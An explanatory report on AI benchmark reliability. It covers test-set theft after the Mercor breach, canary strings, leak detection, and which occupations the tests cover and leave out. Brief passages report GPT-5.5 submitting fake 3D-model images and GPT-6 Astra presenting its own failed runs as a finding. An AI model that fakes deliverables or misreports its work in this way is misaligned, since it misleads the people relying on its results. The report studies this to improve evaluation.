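Theft became a practical concern for the whole industry in spring 2026, when Mercor confirmed a security breach. The breach began with LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI services, after hackers planted malicious code in it. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside investigators were examining the incident.

An extortion group, Lapsus$, then said it had taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about that claim (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). According to Nolan, reports that the breach also exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects are unconfirmed.

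Meta paused its work with Mercor. Early coverage, including TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), relied on a Wired report, but a Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause to The Wall Street Journal and said the company was investigating. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment.

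At least seven class actions followed within weeks over the personal data of people who work through Mercor, including recorded interviews and screenshots of their computers. Developers also worried that the thieves might have learned the developers' methods for selecting data and instructing the people who label it.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the thieves obtained any test tasks, but a developer with tests stored at Mercor still had to decide whether to replace them. At $2,000 a task, replacing a private set of 500 would cost $1 million. Keeping the set would mean trusting scores that might rise because another company had trained on stolen copies, or because someone had posted those copies where web crawlers could find them.

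### Marking, locking and replacing tasks

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's owner puts in every file. It should appear nowhere else, so a developer can search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. The method takes little effort, but it depends on developers running the search, and the string is lost when somebody copies a question into a forum post, translates it or takes a screenshot. Parts of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark that carried a canary string, still got into GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI left the benchmark out of GPT-4's reported results in 2023.

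Owners should mark private files too, because stolen files may end up on the web. A vendor can also give each customer's copy a different string. If a string turns up in public, or a model can complete it from the first half, the vendor knows which copy leaked.

Encryption keeps crawlers from reading a file and protects it in storage. It can't protect a question during a test, because the model has to read the question. Encryption also does little against an attacker who has the keys, and the code planted in LiteLLM was designed to collect login credentials.

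A contract can cover more than training. It can bar the buyer from using the test to choose between experimental versions of a model, or at least require a log of every run. It can also limit which staff have access, forbid the vendor to sell close variants, and set a deadline for reporting a breach. The FrontierMath contributor's objection still applies to most of these terms, because one party can rarely tell whether the other has broken them.

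Replacing tasks regularly limits the damage when the other defences fail. *First Proof* describes RealMath as a public benchmark of research-level questions that relies on new questions from time to time. This approach is expensive for commissioned tasks. At $2,000 a task, replacing a quarter of a 200-task set costs about $100,000 each time. The new tasks may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so the owner needs to run the same models on both before comparing scores.

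Mathematicians can also ask questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. No model can have memorised the solutions, and the owner has no answer key to hide. This protection ends for each problem when someone publishes a solution.

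An answer is harder to check when nobody knows the right one. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, an earlier set, therefore includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains. Open problems can also be so hard that they don't distinguish one model from another. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none in that set. The approach also doesn't transfer easily to writing a lease letter or a nursing care plan, which is familiar work that an expert would still have to judge.

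### Detecting a leak

Only the developer can search its own training data for test questions, so outsiders have to infer a leak from the model's behaviour. They can probe the model for memorised details, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This can prove that a model saw a task, but a model that can't recite a task may still have benefited from seeing it.

Wrong reference answers can help show whether a model has seen a test's answer key. If the wrong answer is a large number that nobody could guess, and a model gives the same number, it may have seen the key. One match proves little, because the model could have made the author's mistake independently, but ten would be hard to explain that way. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose for all models. A model that had memorised the old key would have lost points wherever the reference answer changed, so the rise is modest evidence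 against large-scale memorisation.

A twin test is a new set of tasks written to match an old one as closely as possible. If a model does much worse on the twin, its score on the original was probably inflated. The best-known example is GSM1k, from Scale AI's *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), which is a twin of GSM8K, a public set of school word problems. Scale's annotators wrote more than a thousand new problems without using language models. The researchers checked that the two sets were similar in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve.

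Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems (the first version of the paper put the largest drop at 13). Several model families scored lower at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text, which points to memorisation. But even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen, so they had also learned some arithmetic.

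The leading models' steady scores also suggest that the twin wasn't simply harder, which is the main difficulty with this method. Mercor's extension of BrowseComp, a more recent example, leaves that question open because every model's score fell. A comparison model can help to settle it:

estimated benefit from exposure = tested model's drop − drop of a model that can't have seen the original

Suppose a model scores 90% on the original test and 78% on the twin, while a model trained before the original test existed scores 60% and 56%. The estimate is then 12 − 4 = 8 points. This is rough, because a harder test may not lower a strong and a weak model's scores by the same amount.

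A twin also becomes less reliable over time, because once testers have run it on several companies' servers, its questions are no more secret than those of any other private test. Held-out sets, such as those of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, can serve as standing twins if their owners choose the held-out tasks at random. The comparison is hard to interpret when the held-out tasks and the rest differ in difficulty, as FrontierMath's Tier 4 results show.

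### Secrecy against scrutiny

Outsiders can't correct an answer key they can't see. FrontierMath's errors remained until Epoch AI looked for them itself, and the physicists who audited CritPt had to work out their own answers because the official ones were private. Anyone could inspect SWE-bench Verified's tests, but models could learn its fixes from public code.

The usual compromise is to publish part of the test. Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, enough to show outsiders what the problems look like but far too few to check their quality. If mathematicians solved all 12 and found no faults, up to about 22% of the full set could still be faulty, even if the 12 were a random sample. Publishing tasks when they are retired would help more. Auditors could then examine hundreds of old tasks and estimate how reliable the current ones are, as long as the same people wrote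 and reviewed both.

An owner can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each answer on the day it releases a benchmark. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the answer, but anyone who later sees the answer key can use it to confirm that the owner hasn't changed the answer. It doesn't show whether the answer was correct.

The other compromise is a trusted third party that holds the whole test and runs it for everyone. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath, and it has published results and errors that a vendor might have preferred to keep quiet. But OpenAI paid for the problems, and for a time Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that. A third party would deserve more trust if its contract let it disclose who pays, what each company can see and which faults it finds, all without permission. The third party could also let independent experts pick 40 tasks at random, solve them under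 a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rate. For tests about biological weapons, this may be the only outside check possible, since even retired questions could help an attacker.

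## Which kinds of work do these tests leave out?

Developers rarely say what their private tests cover, so anyone measuring which jobs AI tests include has to rely on the public ones. Mercor compared 29 public benchmarks with O*NET, a US database that lists 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks that people do in them. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five test prompts involve it. By that rule, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks (4.9%) and at least one task in 208 occupations (23%).

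### Matching prompts to jobs

A language model reads each test prompt and tags it with every database task it seems to involve. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues developed this method in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). They checked 90 matches by hand, and two people and the model agreed about 90% of the time. Mercor compared its own tags with experts' tags, but only on its APEX benchmarks.

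The five-prompt rule is easy to satisfy. One of the 22 tasks listed for lawyers is preparing legal documents such as wills, patent applications and leases. Five prompts about leases would be enough to count both that task and the occupation as covered, even if no benchmark included a prompt about patent applications. The average occupation in the database has about 20 tasks, but the 208 covered occupations average only 4.4 covered tasks each.

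| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Community service | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19 of 56 | 34% |
| Arts and media | 13 of 40 | 33% |
| Sales | 6 of 22 | 27% |
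| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |
| The other ten families | 15 of 382 | 4% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others from Mercor's totals. Six of those ten families have no covered occupation at all.

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no test coverage. A good part of this is physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that today's robots can do three quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, and that the tasks they can do take up 34% of working hours. If the other quarter takes a proportionate amount of time, physical work makes up about 45% of all hours. The two estimates use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that nearly half of all working hours go to non-physical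 work with little or no test coverage.

Some of that untested work is close to work that benchmarks cover well. For example, benchmarks test many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do, although AI could affect all three occupations. Mercor finds that test authors favour occupations with a large total wage bill.

Mercor sells tests that could fill these gaps, and some of its choices make the gaps look bigger. It left out benchmarks that models have saturated, limited the number per job family, and included only those that require models to carry out work instead of giving advice. That last rule seems to exclude HealthBench, which may help explain the low figure for healthcare. Mercor calls the results provisional and acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks understates coverage.

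Wang and colleagues, a group of university researchers, found a similar imbalance using a different list. The 43 benchmarks they mapped were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of American workers. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of test examples. They put legal work at 70% digital, and it accounts for 0.3% of examples, or about 58 of 19,179. Mercor's high figure for legal occupations is compatible with this because, under Mercor's rule, a few dozen prompts are enough to cover several occupations.

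### How GDPval chose its occupations

GDPval covers more kinds of skill than any other benchmark Wang and colleagues examined, but it still leaves out most occupations. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, which leaves out construction, transport, farming and education. It then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers.

OpenAI picked the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, 44 in all. Total wages are the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, so a large occupation with modest pay can rank above a small one with high pay. To decide which occupations were mostly digital, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-4o classify every task in an occupation, and gave more weight to frequent and important tasks. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital, so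 the tests would leave out even the digital tasks of an occupation that was 55% digital.

OpenAI reported that the public tasks involve 208 of 1,470 database tasks. The full database has 18,797 tasks, so the 1,470 are presumably only those for the occupations OpenAI chose.

Even within the 44 occupations, GDPval excludes manual work, work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down), and tasks that need personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. A test for property managers could include writing a letter about a leaking roof, but not phoning a tenant to persuade them to let the roofer in.

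Conversations like that are a substantial part of office work. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,464 database descriptions of knowledge work into 18 activities. Teaching, coordinating people and speaking on behalf of a client or organisation account for 2,032 of the descriptions, or 16%. These figures don't count workers or hours, and a written test can cover some of this work, such as drawing up a schedule.

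Hua and colleagues also examined one GDPval task, in which a model creates a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. Experts compare the model's tool with a professional's, but nobody uses it to review a grant, asks for changes or audits the decisions made with it. A good score is therefore much stronger evidence that the model can produce this kind of compliance document than that it can manage grants.

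### Fields that are valuable and easy to check

According to Wang and colleagues, the imbalance exists largely because benchmark authors favour fields where they can write clear instructions and verify the results easily. A program can test a software repair within minutes, but it may take a year to find out whether a manager was right to reorganise a department.

Commercial value can outweigh that difficulty. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by the newsletter SemiAnalysis, with 206 tasks from 14 specialised data suppliers. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading. SemiAnalysis left out government and real estate because it expects the most capable models to have their greatest effect elsewhere. It argues that many tasks are already not worth the price of such a model.

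Choosing tests this way makes sense for someone following the most expensive models, but it is less helpful to a housing officer who wants to know whether a cheaper model can assess applications. If most buyers choose fields this way, the public will know least about how well AI does work that earns AI companies little money.

### Mostly American work

Mercor, OpenAI, and Wang and colleagues all use American data to define work. Their figures don't measure how much testing takes place in Spanish or Hindi, or under French or Indian law. GDPval's experts had worked for some European organisations, including Barclays, SAP and the BBC, but most of the employers listed are American. The only lawyer the paper quotes was a partner at firms in New York and California. Other countries have produced professional tests, such as the Chinese benchmarks ClinConsensus and Xpertbench, but these don't show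 which occupations remain untested there.

How much this matters depends on the field. A bug in a Python program is the same in every country, but the answer to when Anna should sell her condo depends on an American tax exclusion. Translating that question into French would test the model's French, but the model would still be graded on its knowledge of American law. A buyer who wanted to test French tax advice would need a French tax adviser to write a new task. Medicine is in between, because a disease may be the same everywhere while the approved drugs and treatment guidelines differ.

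### Can five people represent a profession?

Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval's experts came from companies of different sizes, locations and specialties. But some occupations may have had only five experts, too few to cover much variety. If a fifth of a profession works in small rural practices, a random group of five will include none of those workers about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33).

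The group also wasn't a random sample, because OpenAI required a record of promotion and management responsibility. The former employers it lists include Goldman Sachs and the law firm White & Case. People with such careers probably know what excellent work looks like at a large firm, but they may be less familiar with the daily work of a solo practitioner.

Experts rated how well each GDPval task represented their occupation, and the average was 4.4 out of 5. But someone rating one task at a time can't tell that a whole type of work is missing. Handshake's survey of 322 investment bankers was a better way to look for such gaps.

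Results for single occupations are also imprecise. Each occupation has only five public tasks, and grading the same tasks more times doesn't add variety, so a win rate near 50% can have a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. Thirty tasks would reduce that to about 9 points.

### Would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. It uses 240 projects, most of them past jobs that freelancers sold to the researchers. Each has the original brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

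The researchers first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that delivered work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to 凤凰网, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Models had looked much more capable on tests of professional tasks in 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its GDPval comparisons.

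Scores for one newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, vary just as widely. The first three below are from Mercor, the fourth from Anthropic's announcement, and the last from Kan and colleagues.

| Test | Work tested | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, corporate law, consulting | 73.5% |
| APEX-SWE | Software engineering | 67.6% |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting | 61.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | About 21% |
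| GDPx | Eleven technical and professional fields | 12% |

The freelance projects include a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. Because that work is different, the lower scores don't prove that the higher ones are inflated, and the 41.3% figure doesn't measure the chance that a model can do an accountant's work.

Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, but their index covers 23 of them. They dropped projects that needed physical labour or contact with the client. They also dropped search-engine optimisation, because evaluators would have had to wait to see whether it worked.

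Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other models up to $50. An agent that spends $150 may cost nearly as much as the freelancer it replaces, since the median freelance price was $200.

Evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because 97.5% of deliveries failed. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of deliveries at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will become a better test of the evaluators as agents succeed more often.

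凤凰网 reports that model graders overestimated success rates on this work, putting GPT-5.5's at nearly three times its true level and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times, though they ranked the models roughly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model itself.

### Less context, and time spent checking

When OpenAI shortened GDPval's requests, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The experiment was small and tested only one model on an early version of the public tasks. The people who produced the human deliverables also knew the full assignment, so some of the drop may reflect an unfair comparison.

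Someone also has to check what a model produces. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time an expert would need to review a model's attempt and redo the task if it wasn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task

Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If an expert reviews each GPT-5 attempt and redoes the 61% of tasks it doesn't win, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. That is only 11% less than the expert would take alone, although GPT-5 works about 90 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, the expert would have been quicker working alone. A model that won 80% would cut the time roughly in half.

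The estimate assumes that experts notice every bad attempt, which is optimistic. It also assumes that they start again whenever the model's work is worse than a professional's, which is pessimistic because they could often correct it instead.

### Two thirds of the criteria, none of the jobs

Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

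The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Under a rubric, it could earn credit for running the experiment and writing up the results, but its conclusion would have misled anyone who relied on it.

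In November Epoch AI tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. This is good evidence that leading a general ranking doesn't make a model ready to do a particular job unsupervised. However, it comes from one research organisation, whose staff were judging whether AI could do their own jobs.

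Epoch AI had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually completed it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score on the remaining tasks will understate how much of Epoch's work AI now does.

### When a narrow test is enough

A test that covers little of the economy can still show whether models are improving, if the tasks and scoring stay the same. Patel and colleagues gave their 615 business-school questions to four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4. Scores rose by about 23 percentage points over two years, and the gains weren't limited to calculations. This is solid evidence that the models got better at analysing business cases. They still have room to improve, because GPT-5.4 earned 87.2% with partial credit but answered only 47.6% of the questions completely.

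A narrow test also needs room for scores to rise. GDPx has plenty, since the best score in late November was 19.3%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%, but the difference is equivalent to about six of the 206 tasks, so their order is uncertain. Safety filters also block some of both models' work in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. A developer could raise its model's score by loosening these filters, without making the model more capable.

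Training on tasks in the style of a test can also raise the score much faster than the model's ability at neighbouring jobs. Tracking a second test, from a field the developer wasn't aiming at, can show whether this has happened. The Remote Labor Index is a partial check, and its scores have risen along with those on professional tests. In 2025, a reader could have correctly predicted from GDPval's results that models would soon do more freelance work, but would have been far off in using them to estimate how much models could already do.

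Hua and colleagues recommend basing decisions about a particular workplace on evidence from actual use, because results also depend on training, supervision and how well the tool fits existing work. Such studies are expensive, often private and hard to compare with one another. Benchmarks are still useful for choosing which models to try first.
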